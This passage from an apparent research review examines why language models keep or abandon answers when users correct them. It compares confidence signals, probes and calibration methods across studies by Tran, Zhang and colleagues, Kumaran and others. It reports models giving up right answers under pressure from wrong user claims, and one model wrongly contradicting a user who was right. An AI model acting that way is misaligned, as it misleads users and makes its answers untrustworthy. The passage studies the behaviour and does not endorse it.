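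The follow-up questions were meant to build on the discussion, so when a false reference reappeared at turn 3, the chatbot had usually been asked two more questions, none of which raised an objection.

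## When a corrected model keeps its false answer

A rise in confidence matters to a user if it predicts that the model will keep a false answer after a correction. Tran used short factual questions to test when open-weight models keep their false answers. In every comparison, Tran kept the first answer the same and varied only the user's next message.

### One first answer, seven different messages

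In one version, the user asked for the answer again, and told the model not to change it unless it was sure it had been wrong. In others, the user agreed with the model, objected without offering an alternative ("I think that's wrong"), or put forward an answer string. The string was either right or wrong, and came with or without an objection. On 200 questions from TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-7B first gave 119 right answers and 81 wrong ones:

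| User's next message | Wrong answers fixed (of 81) | Right answers spoiled (of 119) |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the question | 0 | 5 |
| Agrees | 2 | 8 |
| Objects, names no answer | 12 | 71 |
| States the right answer | 57 | 10 |
| Objects and gives the right answer | 65 | 15 |
| States a wrong answer | 1 | 77 |
| Objects and gives a wrong answer | 0 | 30 |

In some cases, a right answer from the user appeared to make the model's answer worse. Tran attributes at least 80% of these cases to the automatic scoring, which doesn't recognize every form of a correct answer.

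The bare objection did much more harm than good, because it cut accuracy from 59.5% to 30%. He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, offer a simple way to project what more objections would do. If each one spoils a share $p_{TF}$ of the right answers and fixes a share $p_{FT}$ of the wrong ones, accuracy eventually settles at

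$$\mathrm{Acc}_\infty = \frac{p_{FT}}{p_{TF} + p_{FT}}.$$

For Qwen, these shares are 71/119 and 12/81, so accuracy would settle at about 20% if they stayed constant. The shares may change, but the formula fitted He and colleagues' data fairly well. In their tests, Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy on maths questions fell from 41.0% to a low of 29.1% over nine rounds of "You are wrong." When they repeated the question nine times without that remark, its accuracy changed by less than three percentage points.

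Tran concludes that the answer string changes the model's answer and the objection does almost nothing. This fits the results for right answers well, since adding an objection raised the number of repairs only from 57 to 65. It fits the results for wrong answers less well, because adding an objection cut the damage from 77 cases to 30. The reason for this large drop is unclear.

The results for plain statements look like a context effect. Qwen replaced 70% of its wrong answers when the user stated the right one, and 65% of its right answers when the user stated a wrong one, so the truth of the user's statement apparently made little difference. But when the user also objected, Qwen replaced 80% of its wrong answers and 25% of its right ones.

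Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, distinguished even more sharply between right and wrong corrections. After an objection, it accepted the right answer on 50 of the roughly 60 questions it had got wrong, and a wrong answer on only 8 of the roughly 140 it had got right. Copying alone can't explain that difference, because both kinds of objection contained an answer to copy. Phi-4 presumably kept most of its right answers because of its stored knowledge. The difference can also be explained without commitment to false answers, since Phi-4 gave up most of them.

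### Why an error can survive repetition and then yield at once

Repeating the question gives the model no reason to answer differently. Tran also had the models always pick the most probable token, so random variation could not produce a different answer.

Suppose the chatbot has named Dr Telmarick as the discoverer of the moss, and the user asks again. "Telmarick" has a probability of 0.90 and the right name, "Brandt", has 0.01. The model will write "Telmarick" however many times the user asks. It would do the same if "Telmarick" had only 0.30, as long as every other name had less. Then the user says, "I think it was Dr Brandt." If this raises "Brandt" to 0.55 and lowers "Telmarick" from 0.90 to 0.40, the model immediately switches to "Brandt".

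A chatbot that gives the same answer each time it is asked may therefore still change it readily when corrected. Similarly, people who misremember a capital city give the same wrong answer each time someone asks, but most will accept the right one as soon as they hear it.

The request's wording also contributed a little, because it discouraged changes. When Tran sent only "Again, briefly", Qwen corrected four wrong answers and replaced 12 right ones with wrong ones.

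Repetition can work better when the model can find its own mistake. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) planted flaws in replies and had models improve them. The larger model succeeded in 86.3% of cases without feedback and 95.6% with it, while the smaller model succeeded in 42.7% without it and 77.9% with it. A model can often spot a flaw by rereading a reply, but this won't give it a name it never learned.

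Tran's other models also corrected more answers when given the right answer than when asked the question again. Across 12 selected combinations of model and dataset, repeating the question fixed between 0 and 11 answers out of 200 questions, while an objection with the right answer fixed between 48 and 116. The exact wording mattered little. Across 27 everyday paraphrases, messages without an answer fixed an average of about five in 200, and messages with the right one fixed about 55.

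Supplying the right answer worked less well for school mathematics. It corrected 44% of the 174 wrong answers that had remained after the question was repeated, while "Try again" corrected 10%.

Even on the trivia questions, 16 of Qwen's 81 wrong answers stayed wrong after an objection that included the right answer. These are the closest cases to persistence in the experiment, although some may be scoring errors. *Feedback Friction* (2025) investigated why models often fail to fully incorporate feedback. It ruled out the model's confidence, its familiarity with the data and the complexity of the reasoning as causes, but didn't find the mechanism.

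A much larger share of wrong answers persisted after bare corrections in Ni's experiment than in Tran's, perhaps partly because the context for Ni's model included its own reasoning, while the context for Tran's included only a short answer. The models and questions also differed, so the comparison mainly shows that no single rate of persistence applies to all chatbots.

### Trying to repair the error at a third turn

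Tran then took the wrong answers that had survived a repeat of the question and tried other ways to repair them. One was a fresh chat with only the original question. Another continued the conversation but let the model reply "ABSTAIN". A third was an "I don't know" message, which invited another attempt without naming an answer. The last two columns show what happened when the user supplied the right answer, either plainly or as a note that a search had retrieved:

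| Model | Errors tested | Question repeated | Fresh chat | Option to abstain | "I don't know" | Right answer | Right answer as a note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81 | 1% | 0% | 0% | 6% | 78% | 93% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, larger set | 230 | 3% | 5% | 0% | 3% | 92% | 94% |
| Llama-3-8B | 160 | 1% | 0% | 1% | 9% | 89% | 91% |
| Mistral-7B | 139 | 1% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 72% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 61 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 92% | 90% |

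On the first set, Qwen2.5-7B had corrected only three of its 81 errors by the tenth turn of repeated asking. When given the option to abstain, the model declined to answer in 94% of these cases, but it also declined on 62% of the questions it had been getting right.

A fresh chat removes the earlier conversation, so an error that returns there must come from the model's parameters together with the question. However, the zero in the table is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model had first made each error in response to the same question, with no conversation before it. Since it always picked the most probable token, it was almost bound to make the error again.

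The fresh chat also doesn't show whether the conversation made the error harder to correct. To test that, Tran would have had to supply the right answer in both the fresh chat and the long one, and compare how often the correction worked in each. An invented citation might differ from a trivia error. If each fresh chat produced a different invented citation, the conversation would be the main reason the model kept repeating one in particular.

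### The replications and their exceptions

Tran preregistered two replications, choosing the models, questions, messages and criterion before generating any replies. The criterion was that a message without an answer string would correct fewer than 15% of a model's errors. By the planned scoring, every such message met it on all four models.

Some of the samples were small, so this doesn't establish that the true rates are below 15%. Tran therefore ran another test, which wasn't preregistered, with about 300 new errors each for Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-32B. Repeating the question, starting a fresh chat and offering to let the model abstain each fixed at most about 2%. The "I don't know" message fixed about 12% for both models, with a margin of error that extended to 16%. So a prompt that names no answer can probably fix roughly one in ten persistent errors.

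There was also an exception under a different scoring method. The planned method looked for the right answer in the reply. When Tran instead used a language model as a judge and settled disagreements with a further reading, the "I don't know" message fixed 24 of Llama's 160 errors, exactly 15%. But by that method, nine of the 24 original answers had already been right. Without such cases, the rate was about 10%.

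Scoring mattered more for Mistral. The planned method gave credit to any reply that contained the right answer, including replies that rejected it, such as "Norman Rockwell, not Edward Hopper". Such replies show that a model can repeat the user's answer without adopting it. When a language model read Mistral's replies in full, the success rate for corrections that plainly stated the right answer fell from 72% to 55%. For corrections that presented the right answer as a retrieved note, the rate fell from 71% to 25%, which means Mistral failed to accept three quarters of them, a high rate of persistence.

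A chatbot can also accept a correction but keep much of what the mistake produced. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026) describes an assistant that misunderstands what a document is for. When the user explains that it is an engineering postmortem, the assistant adds root causes but keeps the original structure. A chatbot could likewise replace "Dr Telmarick" with "Dr Brandt" but keep the university it had invented for Telmarick. A scorer that only looked for "Brandt" would count this as a complete repair.

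### Evidence with and without the answer

In most of these tests, the user told the model the right answer. Tran also tested something closer to a search tool by inserting one sentence from the documents that accompany each TriviaQA question. Inserting the sentence that a standard ranking method placed first fixed 22% to 27% of the errors, depending on the model. Across the four models, this fixed 90 of 111 errors when the sentence contained the right answer and 20 of 330 errors when it didn't.

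Tran then compared the highest-ranked sentence that contained the answer with the highest-ranked one that lacked it. Sentences with the answer fixed 67% to 76% of the errors, and sentences without it fixed 2% to 12%. When a language model read the replies, the top of that second range rose to 16%.

These sentences could also do harm. Those that didn't contain the answer turned 22% to 70% of the model's correct answers into wrong ones.

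The comparison doesn't show whether the models weighed the evidence or just copied the name, because a sentence that contains the answer usually also provides better evidence. Mistral's results are one sign that evidence may matter. By the stricter reading, a real sentence containing the answer fixed 63% of its errors, while the bare answer presented as a note fixed 25%. But the two tests may not have covered exactly the same questions.

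### When deleting earlier answers helps

A fresh start did not help in Tran's experiment, but removing a model's earlier replies can help when the user has added information since the first answer. In *The Cost of Conversation*, Suresh, Sonale and colleagues (2026) gave models a video and a question, such as which object the user was thinking of. The user gave one true clue per turn, such as that the object "collides with something blue". A guess after the first clue could easily be wrong, and later clues could rule it out.

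Before the final answer, the researchers deleted the model's earlier replies but kept all the clues. Accuracy improved in all six models they tested this way, by 2.4 to 12.1 percentage points. For example, it rose from 40.4% to 52.5% for InternVL3.5-14B and from 48.2% to 53.8% for GPT-4.1. In another version, they replaced the earlier replies with a wrong guess. This lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 44.6% to 15.7%, but GPT-4.1's only from 48.2% to 46.0%.

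The difference from Tran's result makes sense. The trivia models had the same information in the fresh chat as when they first answered, so they made the same mistake. The video models had guessed early, with only some of the clues, and could do better with all the clues once those guesses were gone.

Here, a visible earlier answer made new evidence less effective. That is closer to commitment than keeping an answer when a question is repeated, although the model could also have been copying its early guesses. Telling Qwen3-VL-8B to ignore its earlier answers didn't help, and its accuracy on 300 conversations fell from 58.0% to 54.7%. But for three of the four models compared, a user message identifying the wrong guesses worked about as well as deleting them, so the presence of the guesses alone didn't prevent a correction.

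### Stronger models under pressure

Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026), in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude*, challenged larger models on about 5,100 maths word problems. After a model's first answer, the user asked "Are you sure?", asked whether that specific answer was correct, or suggested that the answer should be 36. None of the solvable problems had 36 as its answer, so no challenge supplied the right answer.

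On the solvable problems, GPT-4o kept 72% to 73% of its wrong answers, depending on the challenge, and over 99% of its right ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept 57% to 59% of its wrong answers and 98% of its right ones, but the figure for wrong answers is uncertain because it had made only about 50 mistakes. Phi-4 kept 75% to 82% of its wrong answers.

In Tran's experiment, Phi-4 accepted most corrections that included the right answer, although it appears resistant to correction here. The tasks differ, but the contrast is a good reason not to infer commitment from a model's response to "Are you sure?" A model may keep its old answer only because it cannot find a better one.

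A version of DeepSeek-R1 with 70 billion parameters was the least stable of the larger models. It corrected 62% to 70% of its mistakes on the solvable problems, but kept only 57% to 69% of its right answers. The study also reports that the model's accuracy after the challenges was 37%, much lower than these figures imply, so the model's exact rates are doubtful.

About half the problems lacked information needed to solve them, so a model that gave a number had no basis for it. Giving such a number is closer to fabrication than making an arithmetic mistake is. GPT-4o kept 73% to 77% of these numbers. Claude kept a little under half when the user questioned its answer without suggesting another. Suggesting 36 made Claude less likely to say that the problem had no solution and more likely to give a new wrong number.

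Other tests give quite different rates. *Study* (University of Arizona News, 2026) reports that GPT-4o corrected its errors every time it got a second chance, in research on whether seven older models would accept or reject false statements. With only two possible verdicts, a model that changes a wrong one is automatically right, whereas in a maths problem it can move to another wrong number.

Several studies also find that wrong answers are less stable than right ones. In *TRUTH DECAY* (Liu, Akalin and colleagues, 2025), users repeatedly challenged Claude Haiku on exam questions with ten options. By the fourth turn, the model was changing up to 50% of its initially wrong answers, compared with about 10% of its initially right ones. This counts against the idea that chatbots are especially committed to their false claims. But the new answer was not necessarily right, since nine of the ten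 options were wrong and the challenges often argued for a wrong one. Under one kind of pressure, the model's accuracy fell from 76.7% after the first follow-up to 30.2% after the seventh.

### Contradicting a user who is right

A chatbot can also reject a true statement when it hasn't given an earlier answer. In July 2026, the blogger shubhamg published *It's Not a Lie If You Believe It*, a study of how Claude models responded to a correct memory of a *Seinfeld* episode. In the episode, Jerry takes a lie detector test after denying that he watches the soap opera *Melrose Place*. His friend George, a habitual liar, only gives him advice.

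The user's message was full of typos but correctly named Jerry as the person who took the test. Claude Opus 4.8 insisted that it was George in 19 of 30 replies. When asked directly who it was, the same model was wrong in 1 of 180 replies. Opus 5 wrongly corrected the user in only 2 of 30 replies to the same message, though it got the direct question wrong in 7 of 90.

These cases aren't persistence as defined here, because the user's true statement came before the model's first answer. But they do show that a model can be given the right answer and still not use it. Repetition can't explain the error, since the model hadn't written anything to repeat. shubhamg suggests that the model favored a more familiar version of the scene, in which the liar takes the lie detector test, over the true one. That is plausible but untested, because the study had no access to the model's probabilities or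 internal activations.

One person did the study and preregistered only the plan for its pilot. Most of the results are exploratory. Claude models did much of the grading, and the author spot-checked it. An earlier automatic grader, which looked for names, produced about ten false findings. The strongest effect comes from a single question. In a broader test of eight facts, Opus 4.8 wrongly corrected the user in 6 of 40 replies, and all six involved sitcoms.

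A model's agreement with a true claim can also be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with the typo-filled message in 31 of 36 replies and declined to answer in the other five, so it appeared to know the episode well. But when shubhamg asked, without naming anyone, who took the test, it was wrong all 36 times. The typo-filled message had supplied the right answer, much as Tran's corrections did, so Sonnet's agreement was no evidence that it could judge whether the answer was true.

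## Which confidence signals go with the answer a model keeps

None of the confidence signals researchers have tested reliably identifies which false answers a model will keep after a correction. The most direct evidence comes from Tran, who measured four signals on the same replies and found that they often moved in opposite directions. It therefore matters which one a study calls "confidence".

### Four signals on the same replies

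Tran recorded verbalized confidence, sequence likelihood, P(True) and the output of a probe for Qwen2.5-7B's first answers to 200 TriviaQA questions, and again after the user's next message. The first answers were right 59.5% of the time. All four signals run from 0 to 1, and the table gives their average change:

| User's next message | Accuracy afterwards | Verbalized confidence | Sequence likelihood | Probe | P(True) |
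|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the question | 57.0% | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.01 |
| Agrees | 56.5% | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | 0.00 |
| Objects and gives a wrong answer | 44.5% | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.26 |
| Objects and gives the right answer | 84.5% | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | 0.00 |

Qwen2.5-7B's verbalized confidence fell after every message, even when the user gave the right answer and this raised accuracy by 25 points. Answer length didn't explain the fall. The fall may be specific to Qwen2.5-7B, because Phi-4's verbalized confidence rose after all four messages.

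Sequence likelihood rose most when the user repeated the question or agreed, and in those cases Qwen mostly repeated its earlier answer. It also rose when the user supplied the right answer. Copying an answer already in the conversation would produce both rises. A wrong answer from the user hardly changed the average likelihood, perhaps because the conversation then contained two competing answers.

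P(True) changed noticeably only when the user gave a wrong answer, after which it fell. About half of that fall came from the 30 conversations in which Qwen gave up a right answer for a wrong one. In these, P(True) dropped by 0.85 on average, so its final average must have been 0.15 or below. Qwen wrote the wrong answer and then, when asked whether it was true, gave "true" a low probability, so a model can evidently switch to an answer that it would rate as false.

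The signals also differed in how well they separated right answers from wrong ones. After the user pushed a wrong answer, the AUROC of sequence likelihood fell from 0.85 to 0.63, while P(True) stayed at about 0.86. Verbalized confidence rose from 0.56, close to guessing, to 0.73.

These comparisons are exploratory. Tran preregistered two other predictions for conversations in which the user pushes a wrong answer. One was that verbalized confidence would rise, but it fell. The other was that the probe would be better than verbalized confidence at predicting whether the second answer was correct, but its advantage was too small to distinguish from chance.

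### A probe frozen after the first answer

The probe deserves a closer look because it reads the model's internal activations, where a disposition to keep an answer might show up before any correction arrives. Tran built it in four steps:

1. Take the activations in the model's last layer for each token of the first answer, and average them into one list of numbers.
2. Rescale each number so that it has the same average and spread across the first answers.
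3. Fit a set of weights that predicts from these numbers whether the first answer is right.
4. Freeze the weights, and apply them to the activations for each later answer.

If $\tilde h_t$ is the rescaled list at turn $t$ and $v$ the list of weights, the probe's output is

$$s_t = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-v \cdot \tilde h_t}}.$$

Suppose the weighted sum $v \cdot \tilde h_t$ is −2 when the chatbot first names Dr Telmarick and −0.5 when it names him again. The output then rises from 0.12 to 0.38. The weights are the same at both turns, so the activations must have changed.

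A probe that measured truth should rise when a wrong answer becomes right and stay level when the model repeats an error. Instead, it rose on 79 of the 80 distinct questions on which Qwen kept a wrong answer after the user repeated the question. The average changes for different outcomes were:

| User's next message | What happened to the answer | Probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the question | Stayed wrong | +0.38 | +0.01 |
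| Objects and gives the right answer | Went from wrong to right | +0.64 | +0.15 |
| Objects and gives the right answer | Stayed wrong | +0.27 | Not reported |
| Objects and gives a wrong answer | Stayed wrong | +0.27 | −0.17 |
| Objects and gives a wrong answer | Went from right to wrong | −0.35 | −0.85 |

Tran concludes that the probe follows the current answer rather than the truth. The claim that it doesn't follow the truth is well supported, because the probe rose both on errors that stayed and on errors that the user fixed. It is less clear that the probe follows the current answer, because it fell when Qwen switched from a right answer to a wrong one, even though the wrong answer was now the current one.

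The starting scores may also explain part of the pattern. Tran fitted the probe on these same first answers, and it separated right from wrong perfectly. Scores therefore started near 0 for wrong answers and near 1 for right ones. This left little room for any change except a rise for wrong answers and a fall for right ones, which is consistent with every sign in the probe column.

To check, Tran refitted the probe on questions other than the ones it scored. After a repeated question, the average rise on wrong answers the model kept was still 0.32 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.20 for Llama-3-8B. The other four models did not show the same result. The rise for Qwen2-7B was too small to distinguish from zero, Mistral-7B and Phi-4 showed a fall, and Qwen2.5-14B showed a fall after a repeated question but a rise after agreement. Before this check, the rise had appeared in all 24 combinations of model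 and dataset, so the first version of the test was misleading.

The rise in the probe signal appears to be real, at least for Qwen2.5-7B, because probes that Tran trained on randomly shuffled labels showed almost no change. This rise was also only weakly related to the rise in sequence likelihood, so the two signals don't simply measure the same thing.

But a real rise in the probe could still be an effect of having the earlier conversation in the context. Tran planned to test this by feeding the answers back to the model without that conversation. The check failed because the procedure didn't reproduce the activations Tran had stored, even for first answers, so it couldn't be used to test later ones.

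### Whether the probe predicts persistence

Repeating the question fixed none of Qwen's wrong answers, so that message can't show whether the probe rises more on errors Qwen keeps than on errors it corrects. The probe had risen on nearly all of these wrong answers, but when the user first gave the right answer in the next turn, Qwen accepted it in 75% to 95% of cases, depending on the phrasing.

The probe's output might still have been higher for the few errors that survived. Tran tested this on three models by checking whether the output at the second turn predicted which errors the right answer would not fix. The AUROC was 0.39 for Llama-3-8B, 0.49 for Mistral-7B and 0.62 for Qwen2.5-32B, all compatible with guessing.

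This is evidence against a strong link, but it can't rule out a modest one. The right answer failed on only about five of the 61 errors for Qwen2.5-32B, too few to estimate an AUROC precisely. The three models also don't include Qwen2.5-7B, where the probe's rise was clearest. The test used the probe's level at the second turn, not its rise since the first.

### Likelihood can rise when a model gives in

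Sequence likelihood can rise even when the model changes its answer. Zhang, Li and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B questions from three datasets, then replied with one of eight persuasive messages, such as "Most people would disagree with this." Calibration error rose by 20 percentage points on TriviaQA, 14 on SciQ (science questions) and 10 on Natural Questions (real search queries).

As noted earlier, the model switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 23.7% of the conversations where likelihood increased, so rising confidence can accompany capitulation. The figure doesn't show that a rise makes capitulation more likely, because we would need to compare these conversations with those where likelihood fell.

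In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) tested six open-weight models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. After the first answer, they inserted six lines that each stated the same wrong answer, such as "The answer is B", without saying who was speaking. The models changed 66.5% of their right answers, compared with 10.3% when the prompt only asked them to double-check.

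Models that switched answers had at first given the right answer an average probability of about 0.90 and the wrong option promoted by the inserted text 0.06. After switching, they gave the wrong answer an average of 0.92. The inserted text produced this high confidence within one turn. The models had never chosen these answers before, so their confidence can't reflect a growing attachment to a claim of their own.

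The models adopted the answer stated in the six lines about as often when it was right as when it was wrong. They switched to the right answer in 63.1% of the cases where they had first been wrong, compared with 66.5% for wrong answers. Paraphrased lines worked about as well as identical ones, so the models weren't just copying the exact wording. They also didn't follow every instruction-like string. When the lines named an option that didn't exist, the models gave up only 15.2% of their right answers.

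Zhang, Li and colleagues also recomputed the sequence likelihood of answers from later turns, using only the original question as context. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, the calibration error at the second turn was 8.1%, compared with 26.4% when the score included the conversation. The answers came from the same conversations in both cases, so most of the extra overconfidence came from the text around them. The effect was smaller for Qwen2.5-7B (24.7% against 33.4%) and Gemma 2 9B (10.3% against 15.5%).

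This is some of the best evidence that the conversation itself inflates token-level confidence. It doesn't show whether the same text also makes a model harder to correct.

### Two studies of the same model

Both Tran and Zhang, Li and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA before and after persuasion, so their calibration errors can be set side by side:

| Signal | Tran, before | Tran, after | Zhang, Li and colleagues, before | Zhang, Li and colleagues, after |
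|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | 23.0% | 41.1% | 24.1% | 33.4% |
| Verbalized confidence | 49.7% | 37.5% | 43.6% | 58.2% |
| P(True) | 22.0% | 20.3% | 31.4% | 38.3% |

Sequence likelihood became less reliable in both studies. Results for the other two signals differed, even on whether the error went up or down. The persuasive messages may explain some of the difference, because Tran's always contained a wrong answer, while only one of the eight used by Zhang, Li and colleagues proposed any answer. The prompts used to elicit confidence could matter too.

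The improvement in the calibration of verbalized confidence in Tran's results is also misleading. The model's average stated confidence was about 30 points too low both before persuasion (28%, with 59% accuracy) and after it (10%, with 44% accuracy). The calibration error fell because some of the first answers had been far too confident, whereas after persuasion nearly all the errors came from too little confidence.

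### Training a score to predict correctness

Zhang, Li and colleagues built a calibrator called MTCal to correct the overconfidence. It is a small neural network that takes the average of the language model's last-layer activations over the conversation and outputs a confidence between 0 and 1. MTCal does not change the language model.

To train it, the researchers sorted the answers at each turn into groups by sequence likelihood and measured how many in each group were right. If only half of the second-turn answers with a likelihood above 0.9 were right, for instance, the target for every answer in that group was 0.5. MTCal then learned to bring its output close to these targets. For a conversation with $T$ turns, let $c_t$ be MTCal's output at turn $t$ and $a_t$ the accuracy of the group that the answer belongs to. The error for that conversation is

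$$\ell = \frac{(c_1 - a_1)^2 + \dots + (c_T - a_T)^2}{T},$$

and training minimizes the average of $\ell$ over all conversations.

On TriviaQA, this cut the second-turn calibration error from 26.41% to 2.31% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 33.38% to 3.05% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 15.46% to 9.15% for Gemma 2 9B. A version that pooled all the turns, instead of measuring accuracy separately at each one, still had an error of 21.29% for Llama, presumably because the same likelihood means something different on a first answer than after an objection.

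MTCal can be well calibrated without separating right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and correctness, improved only from 22.2% to 20.0% for Llama over all turns. A constant confidence of 50% would score 25%. Much of the gain in calibration may therefore have come from lowering confidence to a realistic average.

Even a score that perfectly predicted whether an answer is correct would not predict whether the chatbot will keep it. If the chatbot gives one false answer, "Dr Telmarick", and one true answer, "Paris", a perfect correctness score is 0 for the first and 1 for the second. When the user objects to both, the chatbot might keep both, drop both or keep only one, and the scores would be equally accurate in every case. The user could still use them to decide which answer to check.

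An example conversation from Zhang, Li and colleagues illustrates the difference. Asked for the first monarch of the House of Lancaster, the model correctly named Henry IV, and MTCal gave this answer a confidence score of 0.65. The model kept its answer through two objections, while the score rose to 0.69 and then 0.75. In its next reply, the model switched to Henry of Grosmont, who was never king, and the score fell to 0.44. Confidence was therefore highest just before the model gave in. This is only one conversation, but a user who trusted rising confidence would have expected the model to keep its answer.

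The researchers also used MTCal to make models more resistant to persuasion. Their method, ConfChat, favours tokens with high calibrated confidence and gives extra weight to those that scored well at the first turn. It kept accuracy fairly stable while users pushed back. The extra weight on the first turn could plausibly also make a model keep a false answer after a good correction. The tests don't show whether this happens, because the persuasive messages were not designed to supply the right answer.

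### Verbalized confidence and the decision to commit

A model's stated confidence may help predict what it will do with its answer. In the study where models either passed on an earlier answer or withheld it, Kumaran asked for their confidence before telling them about that choice. The main tests used Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen3 235B on multiple-choice questions.

For each signal, Kumaran computed how well it predicted the decision and how well it predicted correctness, then took the difference:

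$$\Delta = \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{decision}} - \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}.$$

For verbalized confidence, this gap averaged 0.16 across 46 combinations of model, dataset, prompt and confidence format. Token probabilities predicted the two outcomes about equally well, with a gap of only 0.015 in the four models above. They predicted correctness better than verbalized confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80 compared with 0.51 to 0.68. The gap for verbalized confidence was similar in four models that reason before answering, where token probabilities are harder to interpret.

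The gap alone doesn't prove that verbalized confidence measures something besides correctness. Suppose a model states confidences of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% for four answers and passes along those above 75%. Its confidence predicts its decisions perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. If the answers at 70% and 90% are right and the others are wrong, the AUROC for correctness is 0.75. The gap is 0.25, even though the model based its decisions only on its best estimate of correctness.

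Kumaran recognized this problem and removed the part of verbalized confidence that token probabilities could predict. What remained still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). Kumaran takes this as evidence for a separate component related to commitment.

That interpretation is reasonable, but the remainder could also come from an error in the model's estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. If the same error affects both its stated confidence and its later decision, the remainder will predict the decision without predicting correctness. The model would then be acting on a poor estimate, with no separate disposition to keep its answer.

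The activations show a similar pattern. In Gemma 4, a probe on the activations immediately after the answer predicted the model's later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, before the model had seen the prompt for that decision. A probe for correctness reached only 0.66. Some of this gap is expected, because the model makes the decision itself, whereas correctness also depends on facts it may not have learned.

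Kumaran also changed Gemma 4's activations directly while the model was deciding whether to give an answer. The experiment added the average difference in activations between high-confidence and low-confidence answers, minus the part shared with token probabilities. Pushing towards low confidence made the model withhold more answers. Pushing towards high confidence had less effect, probably because the model already gave about 85% of them. So the internal state linked to verbalized confidence can influence what the model does, not just correlate with it.

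No user objected in this study, so it doesn't show that the same state makes a model resist correction. Tran's results are also a reason not to use a change in verbalized confidence to judge whether a model will keep its answer. When the user repeated the question, Qwen2.5-7B's verbalized confidence fell on average, yet the model corrected none of its wrong answers.

### Confidence before the objection

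In the latitude experiments, Kumaran and colleagues found that models changed their answers less often when their initial confidence was higher. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) found a similar pattern when models had answered multiple-choice questions correctly and the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The probability of the first answer predicted which right answers the models would abandon, with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.80 for Qwen3 4B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo-2 7B.

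High initial confidence did not guarantee that a model would keep its answer. Qwen3 4B abandoned 11.3% of the right answers it had given a probability of at least 90%, not much less than the 13.6% it abandoned overall. Initial confidence was also a weaker guide when the prompt contained a rival answer. In Hu and Qu's experiment, its median AUROC for predicting which right answers would change was only 0.62. Even when a model started with a probability above 0.99, the six lines changed its answer more than half the time.

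A model can also start out less confident in the answers it keeps than in those it later changes. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026), a study of persuasion over several turns, found that in most models the answers that never changed had the highest and most stable confidence. But for Qwen2.5-7B, these answers started with an average confidence score of 2.85, while those that later changed started at 3.59 to 4.01. The study also found that confidence tended to fall sharply before an early change of answer. A fall in confidence may therefore be a sign that a model is about to give in, but this doesn't show that a rise means it will keep its answer.

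Even when a model is equally confident in two claims, its confidence in one can be easier to shift. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that is equally sure that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway, but also finds it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden. Its confidence in the claim about Oslo should be easier to shift. They used probes to estimate how often a claim would stay believable given each of the other claims that the model didn't reject, and called this the claim's stability.

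Dies and colleagues then paired claims with similar probabilities but different stability, and challenged them three times in 12 open-weight models. The less stable claims shifted more in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, but the differences were small and were clearly above zero in only 11. They also counted rises in probability the same way as falls, so a claim could score as fragile because the model became more confident in it.

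Most of this evidence concerns right answers and may not carry over to false ones. Lee trained a probe to separate wrong answers that a model kept from those it corrected, then applied it to right answers. The probe helped somewhat to predict which right answers the model would abandon when it had to reply briefly. When the model could reason at length, adding the probe did not improve predictions based on initial confidence. What makes a model keep an error may therefore differ from what makes it keep a right answer.

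Qwen3 4B also corrected more of its wrong answers after the objection when it was allowed a longer reply. It corrected 12.3% with a limit of 96 tokens and 43.2% with a limit of 1,024. Its first answers and their probabilities were nearly the same in both cases, so confidence before an objection can't by itself determine how many errors survive.

The closest test for false answers is in *Feedback Friction*. Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick had up to ten attempts to multiply five-digit numbers, with feedback from a model that knew the solution but didn't reveal the final answer. The average token probability of the first attempt didn't predict final accuracy or the amount of improvement. But that average covered the whole output, so it may have hidden low or high confidence in the step that was wrong.

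As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have tested whether a rise in token probability before a correction predicts persistence after it. The studies above either measure confidence at one point, measure its change without a later correction, or use a different signal. Tran's data include most of what such a test would need, with sequence likelihoods from before and after a repeated question in conversations where the model is then given the right answer. After that answer was stated plainly, about 18 of Qwen2.5-7B's 81 persistent errors remained. A first test could compare the earlier rise in likelihood on those 18 with the rise on the other 63, but with so few remaining errors, it would probably detect only a strong relationship.

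## How to separate commitment from the effect of context

A model that always picks its most probable answer will give a high probability to whatever answer it keeps. Suppose a user tells the chatbot that Dr Brandt, not Dr Telmarick, described the moss. In the chatbot's next reply, "Telmarick" has a probability of 0.6 and "Brandt" has 0.3, so the chatbot keeps "Telmarick". Researchers who collected many such replies would find high confidence in the answers the chatbot kept, but this result is guaranteed when the model chooses each answer by its probability. The effect is weaker, but still present, if the model draws answers at random in proportion to their probabilities.

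To avoid this circularity, researchers have to measure the rise in confidence before the correction and persistence after it. The test proposed here uses controls from published studies, but nobody appears to have combined them. Anyone who can run an open-weight model could try it on short factual questions.

### Measuring the rise

In the basic conversation, the model answers a question at turn 1, and the user's next two messages lead it to repeat the answer. At turn 4, the user corrects it. Researchers compare the claim's probability at turns 1 and 3, then record whether the model still makes the claim after the correction.

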